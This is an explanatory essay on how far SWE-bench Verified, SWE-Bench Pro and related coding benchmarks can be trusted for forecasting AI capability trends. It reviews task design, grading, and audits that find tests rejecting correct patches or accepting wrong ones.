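# How reliable are coding benchmarks as data for forecasting AI capability trends?

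## What is a repository-level coding benchmark, and how do forecasters use its scores?

A repository-level coding benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI agent must change an existing software project and a program grades the change by running code. A repository is a project's folder of source files together with the record of past changes. Simpler coding tests have a model write a short program from scratch, but in these tasks the agent must search a large body of code that other people wrote, find a fault and repair it without breaking anything else. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, and several later ones follow its design.

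AI developers often report scores on these benchmarks when they release a model. The scores are convenient for forecasting because they are public, they go back to 2023, and each is a single number. Forecasters can plot them by date and extend the trend line. How reliable that forecast is depends on what goes into each score, starting with the individual task.

### One task, from the issue to the verdict

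A user of Django, a framework for building websites in the programming language Python, reported that its username check accepted names ending in a line break. Django compared each name with a pattern that listed the permitted characters and ended in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of a text, but it also matches just before a final line break. The fix changed two lines, one in each of two versions of the check, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

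SWE-bench uses this report as a task, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the report's title and fix. An agent attempting the task receives the text of the report, which programmers call an issue, and the project as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the reference patch, also called the gold patch, the human-written change that originally resolved the issue. It also does not see the hidden tests, the small programs that will grade its work.

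A language model cannot open files or run commands by itself, so it works inside a scaffold, software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, prompts and limits. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a scaffold called SWE-Agent, which has a search tool, a viewer that shows a file 100 lines at a time, and an editor that checks the code for errors. The agent's finished edits form a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

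The grading software applies that patch to the project and runs two groups of hidden tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. For the username task, such a test would check that Django rejects a name with a trailing line break. These tests can be as short as one line. In a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the one-line test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for that same text. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They catch a patch that fixes the fault but breaks something else, for example by making the username pattern reject valid names.

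The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. The tests don't compare the text of the two patches, so an agent that left Django's pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks could also succeed, as long as the tests checked only behaviour.

A false rejection occurs when a correct patch fails because the tests require a detail that isn't in the issue. A false acceptance occurs when a wrong or incomplete patch passes because the tests are too loose. A broken task is one whose prompt or tests are so flawed that its result does not show whether the agent solved the problem. A benchmark's attainable ceiling is the highest score open to an agent that solves every task as stated and knows nothing about the hidden tests. False rejections lower this ceiling below 100%.

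Agents can also score above that ceiling if they have access to the answer. The Django fix has been on the public internet for years, so a model may have seen it in training (contamination), or an agent may find it during the test, in the project's history or on the web (answer retrieval).

### The main benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI suspected that many of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 it hired 93 developers with Python experience to review a random sample of 1,699. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue text was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that received a 2 or 3 from any developer or had another major flaw, which removed 68.3% of the sample. From the remaining tasks, it kept as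 many as it could of those rated as taking over an hour, then added others at random to reach 500. OpenAI released the subset jointly with the SWE-bench team.

The set of tasks is narrow. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of them come from Django and over 80% from the five largest projects. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They put only three tasks above four hours. The reference patches are correspondingly small, averaging 5 changed lines in the quickest group, 14 in the next and 50 for tasks estimated at one to four hours. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

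The time estimates are guesses, and they may be low. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had engineers carry out six of the tasks. The four labelled as taking under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain point out that six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 494. Any conversion of scores into hours of human work is therefore uncertain too.

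Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages (Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript), according to the Center for AI Safety's note *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview says the tasks come from actively maintained projects and involve larger changes across several files. The grading works as in SWE-bench: new tests must pass and existing functions must keep working. An automated process collects the tasks, again from the recorded history of software projects, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

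A separate family of benchmarks measures how much faster an agent can make a working program without changing what it does. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examine three of them: GSO (102 tasks), SWE-Perf (140) and SWE-fficiency (498). The grader times the old program, the agent's version and the version with the reference patch. If the old program takes 12 seconds and the new one takes 10, the speedup is 12/10, or 1.2. For timing, GSO uses performance tests generated for the purpose, SWE-Perf uses tests that the projects already had, and SWE-fficiency uses scripts that put a typical load on the code.

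Speed is harder to measure and score than pass or fail. The same program's running time varies slightly from run to run, because the processor is also handling other work or because the data it needs may or may not already be in fast memory. Results can change completely on a different machine. A replay runs an unchanged patch again, on the same or another machine, to check whether its result holds. Speed also complicates the scoring rule, the formula that turns results on single tasks into one leaderboard score. On SWE-bench, the score is the share of tasks resolved. A speed benchmark's rule must also set how much credit a patch gets for making the program faster, but not as fast as the reference patch does.

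### The record of top scores

Most of the figures below come from the developers themselves. The June 2026 entries are Anthropic's own results, which the trade publication R&D World (2026) tabulated.

| Date | Benchmark | Score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Claude 2 | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | 20% | best agents on the leaderboard | OpenAI |
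| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| about August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% | best at the time | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% | best at the time | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Verified | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World |
| eight months before the 80.3% | Pro | 23.3% | best at the time | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Pro | 77.8% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
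| June 2026 | Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World |

The rows do not form one series. GPT-4o resolved a third of Verified in August 2024, but only 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. A chart that joined the two sets would seem to show the model's ability doubling when the model had not changed. Part of the increase comes from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level.

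The top score on Verified has risen unevenly. It gained about 42 points in the year to August 2025 and 6 points in the next six months. In February 2026, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due more to the models or to the dataset, and stopped reporting Verified scores (it later withdrew its recommendation of Pro as well). Six weeks after OpenAI stopped reporting scores, Anthropic published one 13 points higher. A forecaster who had fitted a line to the previous six months would have expected a gain of one or two points.

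### From a score to a forecast

The simplest method is to fit a curve to scores by release date and read off when it reaches a chosen level. Forecasters usually use an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, because a percentage cannot exceed 100. This method needs only the scores and release dates, but it predicts only benchmark scores. A forecast of 95% on SWE-bench Verified by a given month does not show what a system with that score can do elsewhere. The scores should also come from comparable set-ups. For this reason, CAIS runs every model in the same scaffold to track progress on SWE-Bench Pro since GPT-4o, whereas developers usually report scores from a scaffold they chose themselves.

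Another route converts the scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The analyst needs an estimate of human working time for each task. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and a common way to describe the fall is

P(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

where P(L) is the chance that the model completes a task of length L, b sets how steeply success drops, and H is the horizon. At L = H the formula gives one half. The forecaster then plots H by date and extends that line instead. Hours of work mean more to most people than points on a leaderboard, and hours have no upper limit. The difficulty is that Verified holds only 45 tasks rated at more than an hour. For a model that resolves over 90% of the set, the length at which it would fail half the time probably lies beyond nearly everything in the benchmark,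 and the value of H then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of tasks.

Coding scores can also feed into a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The estimate accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so it can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if nobody ran both on the same tests. A flaw in one benchmark affects the index less than it affects that benchmark's own scores, provided that the other benchmarks don't share it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is one example. Anthropic keeps an internal version and includes Claude Mythos Preview's place on the index's trajectory when assessing how far the model could act on its own.

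Benchmark scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions a model needs. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and it said it built Verified partly to avoid underestimating models. If faulty tests lower a score, a company may notice too late that a model has reached a risk level.

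### Level, ranking and rate of change

A benchmark can be reliable enough for one purpose but not for another. A manager deciding whether an agent can take over small bug fixes needs an accurate score, so that 80% means the agent solves about four in five such problems. A buyer choosing between two models needs only the ranking to be right, even if the scores themselves are off. At the top, a few tasks can decide the ranking. In Anthropic's comparison on Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 80.6%, a difference of one task out of 500. Claude Mythos Preview leads both by 13 points, or about 65 tasks, so a few doubtful tasks would not change its rank.

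A forecast depends most on the rate of change, so the size of an error in the scores matters less than whether it stays the same from one model to the next. If the tests for a tenth of the tasks reject every correct patch, a perfect agent scores only 90%. But the better model still tends to score higher, and if the flawed tasks are otherwise typical, every measured gain is just a tenth smaller. A changing error is worse for a forecast. If the tests are sound but each new model has seen more of the answers in training than the last, that might add three points per release. No single score would be far off, but the trend would rise by three points per release even if the models' skill hadn't changed, and the error would grow the further the forecaster extended it.

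Some safety thresholds are defined by rates of progress. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is the point where two years of progress happen in one. The company found that Claude Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

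## Do the tests reject correct solutions?

Some tests reject correct solutions because they were written to accompany a particular fix. When a programmer fixes a fault in an open-source project, they submit the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers discuss and then merge into the code. The programmer usually includes new tests in the same pull request. Because the fix already exists, the tests only have to confirm that it works and detect later changes that break it. A test can therefore check the exact wording of an error message, or call a helper function that the programmer has just written, without causing problems within the project.

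A benchmark uses the same tests to grade fixes by agents that never saw the original fix. If the tests happen to check a choice that the programmer could have made differently, that choice becomes a hidden requirement. OpenAI adds that issues and pull requests often grow out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors, so the issue text, the merged code and the tests do not always match. The tests may depend on a decision made during the discussion that nobody added to the issue.

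Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give a small example from Django. A form field for choosing dates crashed when it received a very large year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead of crashing, but the hidden test passes only if it returns the text "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably return the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test even though it stops the crash.

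### Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified

Pylint checks Python code for errors, and its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of the classes in a program. Python programmers can add type hints, such as `a: str = None`, which means that `a` should hold text. The task pylint-4551 is based on an issue in which a user reported that pyreverse ignores these hints and asked for something like `a : String` in the diagram.

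The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. The issue does not mention that name. An agent might name its function something else, or put the same logic inside an existing function, and still produce the right diagram. But when the grading software opens the test file, Python reports an error at the import line. None of the tests in that file run, and the agent's patch fails without any check of the diagram.

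The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form x^n = a mod p, so it looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 whenever p divides a. In the issue's example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, and both 0^5 and 17 × 17 leave no remainder when divided by 17. An agent that adds a check for this case has fixed everything reported in the issue.

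The original pull request, however, closed three issues. It also made the function work for composite (non-prime) values of p. SWE-bench took the task description from one of the three issues and the tests from the whole pull request. OpenAI found that models often implement the described fix correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI called the pylint tests "narrow", because they enforce one way of writing the fix, and the SymPy tests "wide", because they check behaviour that the description leaves out. It later renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The second new name describes a fault in the prompt instead of the tests. Either view is defensible, because maintainers could repair the SymPy task by dropping the extra tests or by adding the two missing issues to the description.

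### How many tasks in Verified are flawed?

Both tasks got through the 2024 screening. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 49 tasks (35.5%) the tests were too strict, in 26 (18.8%) they tested unstated behaviour, and 7 (5.1%) had other problems.

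The engineers found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in Verified. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is therefore at least 16%, and it may be higher because the engineers did not examine the other 362.

OpenAI overstates the difficulty of many of the flawed tasks when it describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it failed only about 30 tasks and must have passed at least 50 of the 82. An agent can pass such a task by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering the original fix. The tests for these tasks can therefore reject correct patches, but they will still accept some.

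An earlier estimate was much lower. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in Verified were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best agents on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved, the figure rises to 10%.

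Brand and Denain meant this as an upper bound, so they judged tasks strictly. For instance, they counted one task as invalid because its issue described a fault with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. Even so, the top of their range is well below OpenAI's minimum.

The estimates differ mostly because the two audits reached different verdicts on hard tasks, and much less because they counted different numbers of them. Applying Brand and Denain's 35% to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 flawed tasks, or just under 10% of Verified, which is the top of Brand and Denain's range. Chance explains only part of the gap. With 40 tasks inspected, the 95% interval around 35% runs from about 22% to 50%, which is still below OpenAI's 59%. The two sets of hard tasks also differed, which may matter. OpenAI's procedure was also more likely to find flaws, because at least six reviewers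 examined each task and a report from any one of them triggered a further check.

Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed" but still quotes an error rate of 5–10%. Neither the page nor the FAQ on Epoch AI's benchmarking site explains the label. The two are compatible because the page says that Epoch AI "previously estimated" the rate, so the figure is from June 2025, before OpenAI's audit, and is not a new estimate. The label may reflect that audit, or it may refer to contamination, which an error rate for tests and issue texts does not include.

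### Audits of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is designed to prevent such mismatches. Each prompt contains a problem description, a list of requirements and a list of interfaces, which gives the names and inputs of new functions. In this format, the prompt for the pylint task could have included the name `get_annotation`.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit still found many flawed tasks. OpenAI used an automated filter to check the prompts, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

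In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times inside the project itself, where they could run tests and read neighbouring code, which sometimes settles a detail that the prompt leaves open. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. The result was 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task's prompt, tests and reference patch and formed a view before seeing any automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and retracted its February recommendation of Pro.

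The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a flawed task from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, in which the prompt called for a single space but the hidden test required two. It also reports that the agents and the engineers agreed in 74% of cases. This figure measures how often the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' when the agents had assigned a task to a category of flaw, not how often the two reviews agreed that a task was broken.

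Three of OpenAI's four categories of flaws lead to false rejections: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. The fourth, tests that check too little, lets incomplete patches pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' figure falls to about 25% and the agents' to about 23%. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks can fail a correct patch, and most of their disagreement is about tests that are too loose. The subtraction is rough because the engineers often gave a task several labels and some tasks have tests too strict in one place and too loose in another.

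Scale AI and Reflection AI have since repaired Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the public set. They count each task once, under the flaw that its main change addressed.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | Tests check behaviour, names or files that the prompt never mentions | 119 | 22 |
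| Contradiction | The prompt says one thing and the tests check another | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or environment | The set-up decides the result whatever the patch does | 228 | 19 |
| Insufficient tests | Part of the change goes unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| Leaked solution | The prompt gives away details of the tests or the fix | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Rewording and miscellaneous removals | 15 | 6 |

Unstated requirements and contradictions affect 156 Pro tasks, or 21%, which is close to OpenAI's figures when loose tests are excluded. The largest group consists mainly of tasks whose grading files the team changed, for example so that the software runs only the relevant tests. These changes don't prove that a correct patch had ever failed, so it would be wrong to conclude that two thirds of Pro rejected correct patches.

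In some cases, the grading did reject correct solutions. One task from the Flipt project requires the agent to update a sample settings file, and the hidden tests come with their own edit to the same file. The old grading software could not combine the two edits, so it recorded a failure. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed 44 runs between them because of this kind of clash.

Two other audits of Pro are harder to use. An anonymous forum commenter who checked the full public set estimated that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable, but did not explain the method. Datacurve reports that Pro's tests produced 25% false negatives and 8% false positives. A false-negative rate is normally the share of correct patches that fail, while OpenAI's 34.1% is the share of tasks with a flaw, so the two figures are not comparable. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to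 introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis has already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents.

### Why the estimates differ

Aggarwal and Hu rated every task in both benchmarks, which avoids the problem of choosing which tasks to inspect. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the prompt and the fail-to-pass tests for each task, but not the project's code or the reference patch. They asked each model whether the tests would accept every correct fix by competent developers who know the project but have read only the prompt. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 means that the tests require one valid choice among several and 4 means that they check how the programmer wrote the fix. A task counted as flawed only if both models rated it 3 or higher.

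Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on 206 tasks for which earlier human reviews and agents' results had already shown whether the tests were too strict. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks with strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%).

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks examined | Who judged | Share of the benchmark |
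|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | Verified | 40 that five agents all failed | analysts | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | six or more engineers per task | 16%, a minimum |
| Aggarwal and Hu, 2026 | Verified | all 500 | two language models | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | agents and a researcher | 27%, including loose tests |
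| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | the same 286 | five engineers per task | 34%, including loose tests |
| Dan and colleagues, 2026 | Pro | all 731 | agents and engineers | 21%, unstated or contradictory requirements |
| Aggarwal and Hu, 2026 | Pro | all 731 | two language models | 35% |

The models' mistakes do not explain the higher figure for Verified. If they catch 89% of flawed tasks and wrongly flag 4% of sound ones, the true share follows from

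true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

which gives (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22%. The missed tasks and the wrongly flagged ones nearly cancel out. This correction assumes that the models are as accurate on borderline tasks as on the clear cases in the check, which nobody has measured. Nor is there a set of known sound tasks for Pro, so its 35% is less certain.

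How strictly a judge defines a flaw matters more. Aggarwal and Hu told their models to flag a task if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests demand. Most of the flagged tasks in Verified are mild cases. Only 39 received the top rating from both models, or 8% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range. The same ratings can therefore give an estimate of 8% or 23%, depending on whether a test for one exact error message counts as a flaw.

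The measured error rate also depends on who judges the tasks. On Pro, the engineers and the agents reviewed the same 286 tasks, and the engineers called more of them broken. GPT-6.1 Sol on its own flagged 18% of the sound tasks in the check, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4%. Access to the code could raise or lower the rate. A judge that sees only the prompt and the tests may flag a detail that the project's conventions settle, but it may also miss a test that conflicts with existing code. Any report of a benchmark's error rate therefore needs to include the definition of a flaw and who applied it.

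### The objection to auditing only failures

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that because OpenAI selected tasks that a model had failed for its February audit, the sample can show how tests go wrong but not how often they do so across the benchmark. Estimating that rate would take a representative sample.

The ratings of all 500 tasks show how much the selection matters. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents on the leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. Applying OpenAI's 59.4% to the whole of Verified would therefore greatly overstate the share of flawed tasks. The 16% figure is a share of all the tasks in Verified, but it includes only the flaws that the engineers found, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

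The ratings do not resolve another part of the objection. An auditor who starts from failures will find correct patches that the tests rejected but will miss wrong patches that passed, because the leaderboard lists those as successes. OpenAI's February audit therefore gives evidence that strict tests lower scores, but it does not show whether scores are too low overall, since loose tests may raise them by as much or more. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for strict tests, so their study has the same limitation. OpenAI's July audit did look for loose tests, but its engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

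Adding stricter tests to catch wrong patches can also cause correct ones to be rejected. SWE-ABS, a project that adds such tests to Verified, reviewed all 500 tasks before its main evaluation. In 53 of them, it found new tests that were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch, and had to revise or remove them.

### Were the rejected patches correct?

A strict test can reject a correct patch, but the patches it rejected were not necessarily correct. An agent may have misunderstood the issue as well as missed the hidden detail. Determining whether the rejected patches were correct requires experiments that run code.

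One approach is to write a patch that ought to pass. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies it to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. For each suspicious check in the tests, an agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. The audit found false rejections in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and agents from two different developers both confirmed 963 of them. Running the tests proves that the alternative patch fails, but the judgment that it is a reasonable answer to the task still comes from a language model.

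Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches that agents had already submitted for flagged tasks in Verified. These patches had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, so they had not broken anything else. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issue did not state, usually by changing about 11 lines of code. A loosened set of tests counted only if it still failed on the unrepaired project and still accepted both the reference patch and the patches that had resolved the task before. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

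Looser tests let more patches through whether or not the original tests were unfair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither model had flagged, telling Claude to loosen something anyway. On those tasks, 29% of 417 patches passed. Most of the passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 32-point difference between 61% and 29% is better evidence of unfair tests than the 61% alone, although its 95% interval is wide, from 14 to 50 points. Claude was also one of the two judges that had flagged the tasks, so the experiment is not a fully independent check on the ratings.

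The repair of Pro provides stronger evidence, because the engineers changed the prompts but not the hidden tests. In one task, the agent had to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. One hidden test included an application stored as `Sample.app` whose name the program could not read, and the test passed only if the program listed "Sample". The prompt did not include the rule that the program should drop `.app`, and every agent failed. Dan and colleagues added the rule to the prompt, and all five systems they tested then solved the task. They tracked 27 tasks repaired this way. Every system had failed 18 of those tasks before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18.

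The tests did not change, so a looser standard cannot explain these gains. The agents could write the code once they knew what the tests required. Extra instructions can also make a task easier in other ways, so the team also gave each edited prompt to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 now resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, but part of that score comes from removing 89 tasks, and the model may have seen some of the public fixes in training.

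## Does a passing patch really solve the problem?

Hidden tests can also be too loose. A few examples are enough to confirm that a finished fix works, but an agent's patch may handle those examples and fail on others. Accepting such patches makes the agent's score too high.

Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, has a function that fits a curve through points with coordinates x and y. One SWE-bench task asks for a version that handles missing data. An agent built by IBM wrote a patch that deletes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the hidden test, in which both lists have missing values, but it fails when only x has a missing value. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the fault by adding a test for that case.

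A patch can also break something that the grader never checks, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. One Django task requires session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. A patch from the agent CodeStory passed the selected tests, but Django's existing function for reading the older format could not read the patch's output. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found the fault by running all the project's tests, including one in another file that catches it.

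The grading software can also make mistakes. It identifies which tests passed from the log of the test run, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that it misread entries running over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test and lost the real name. Their corrected version changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified, and 79 patches that had counted as passing now failed.

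### How many passing patches are wrong?

The simplest check is to run the tests that a project already has. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches from three agents that had scored between 53.0% and 62.2% on Verified. They ran every test file in each project, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch, and looked for tests that only the reference patch passed. They repeated those tests 20 times to exclude any that fail at random, and ignored tests of code formatting. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. This is strong evidence of false acceptance because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

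Existing tests cannot reveal a fault that no developer thought to test for. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early study, had people read the patches. They classed 12.5% of one GPT-4 agent's passing patches on Verified as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete. Reading patches is slow and must be repeated for each new agent, so later teams had language models write new tests instead.

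Yu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and the project's code, and had it choose where to add new tests and write them. Two members of the team examined each case where the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found that the original tests were too weak in 26 Verified tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 (15.7%) failed the new ones. The share of all passing patches would be much lower, since the other tasks added no failures. The method also needs a passing patch to compare with the reference patch, so it could not strengthen the tests for tasks that no agent had solved.

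Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that gives GPT-4o-mini the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. For example, one SymPy task involved a bug that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic simplification switched off. CodeStory's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever simplification was off. PatchDiff produced a test with a truly imaginary coordinate, which SymPy should reject. The reference patch rejected it, but CodeStory's accepted it. In all, PatchDiff found differences in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

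*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the parts of the code that the reference patch affects, concentrating on lines that no test had yet run. A model then wrote subtly wrong variants of the reference patch that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

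| Study | Passing patches on Verified | Check | Share rejected | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | one agent's | people read the patches | 22% | about −5 points |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, on 26 tasks | new tests | 15.7% | −1.4 for the top agent, including log corrections |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | all existing tests | 7.8% | −4.5 on average |
| Wang and colleagues | the same 877 | new tests and manual review | 11.0%, extrapolated | −6.4 on average |
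| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | new tests | 19.8% | −14.6 on average |

Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored only 45.9%. The average score on those tasks fell by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. They chose the 150 from tasks that at least one agent had solved, so the drop does not apply directly to the whole of Pro.

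### Which of the rejected patches are really wrong?

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* explains that running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass or leave it unchanged. A lower score alone therefore does not prove that the old one was inflated. Someone also has to determine whether the newly rejected patches are wrong, which is often impossible.

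Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the reported problem but broke something else, 6 solved only part of the problem, and 5 made irrelevant changes or contained plain errors.

A task from Matplotlib, another charting library, shows why the reviewers left so many cases undecided. According to the issue, Python cannot save a chart to disk because it cannot save the canvas, which is part of the chart. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out of the saved file, so a chart loaded from that file has no canvas. With the reference patch, the canvas remains available after loading. The issue does not specify which behaviour users need, so the reviewers had no basis for calling either one wrong.

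To estimate the overall error rate, Wang and colleagues assumed that the 260 differing patches were wrong at a rate of 22 in 77, which gives about 74 wrong patches. They added 23 patches that failed the developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged, for a total of 97, or 11% of the 877. Counting these patches as passes inflates the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 points (their abstract gives 6.2). The 11% estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the error rate would be 31%.

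The 19.8% in the SWE-ABS study warrants more caution. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the other 18 to less common kinds of error. They had no category for patches that might be correct, whereas Wang and colleagues could not tell whether two thirds of the patches in their sample were correct. Some of the 2,184 rejections are probably unclear cases too.

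Even the leading example from Yu, Cao and colleagues is open to dispute. The issue is a request for Django to start the PostgreSQL database client in a new way and pass it the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program can pass to another. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches don't, and they fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an auditor looking for overly strict tests could flag this one for the same reason OpenAI's engineers flagged tests in the original benchmark.

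The result also depends on how the team writes and screens the tests. Without the 53 tasks in which the team had to correct overly strict new tests, the rejected share falls to 15.2%. On a random sample of 50 tasks, tests written by GPT-5 lowered scores by 19.4 points, while those written by GLM-4.7 lowered them by 15.9. Together, these studies suggest that at least 8% of passing patches from 2025 agents were wrong, and probably more than 11%, because some of the undecided patches are likely to be wrong. The 20% figure is a less certain upper estimate.

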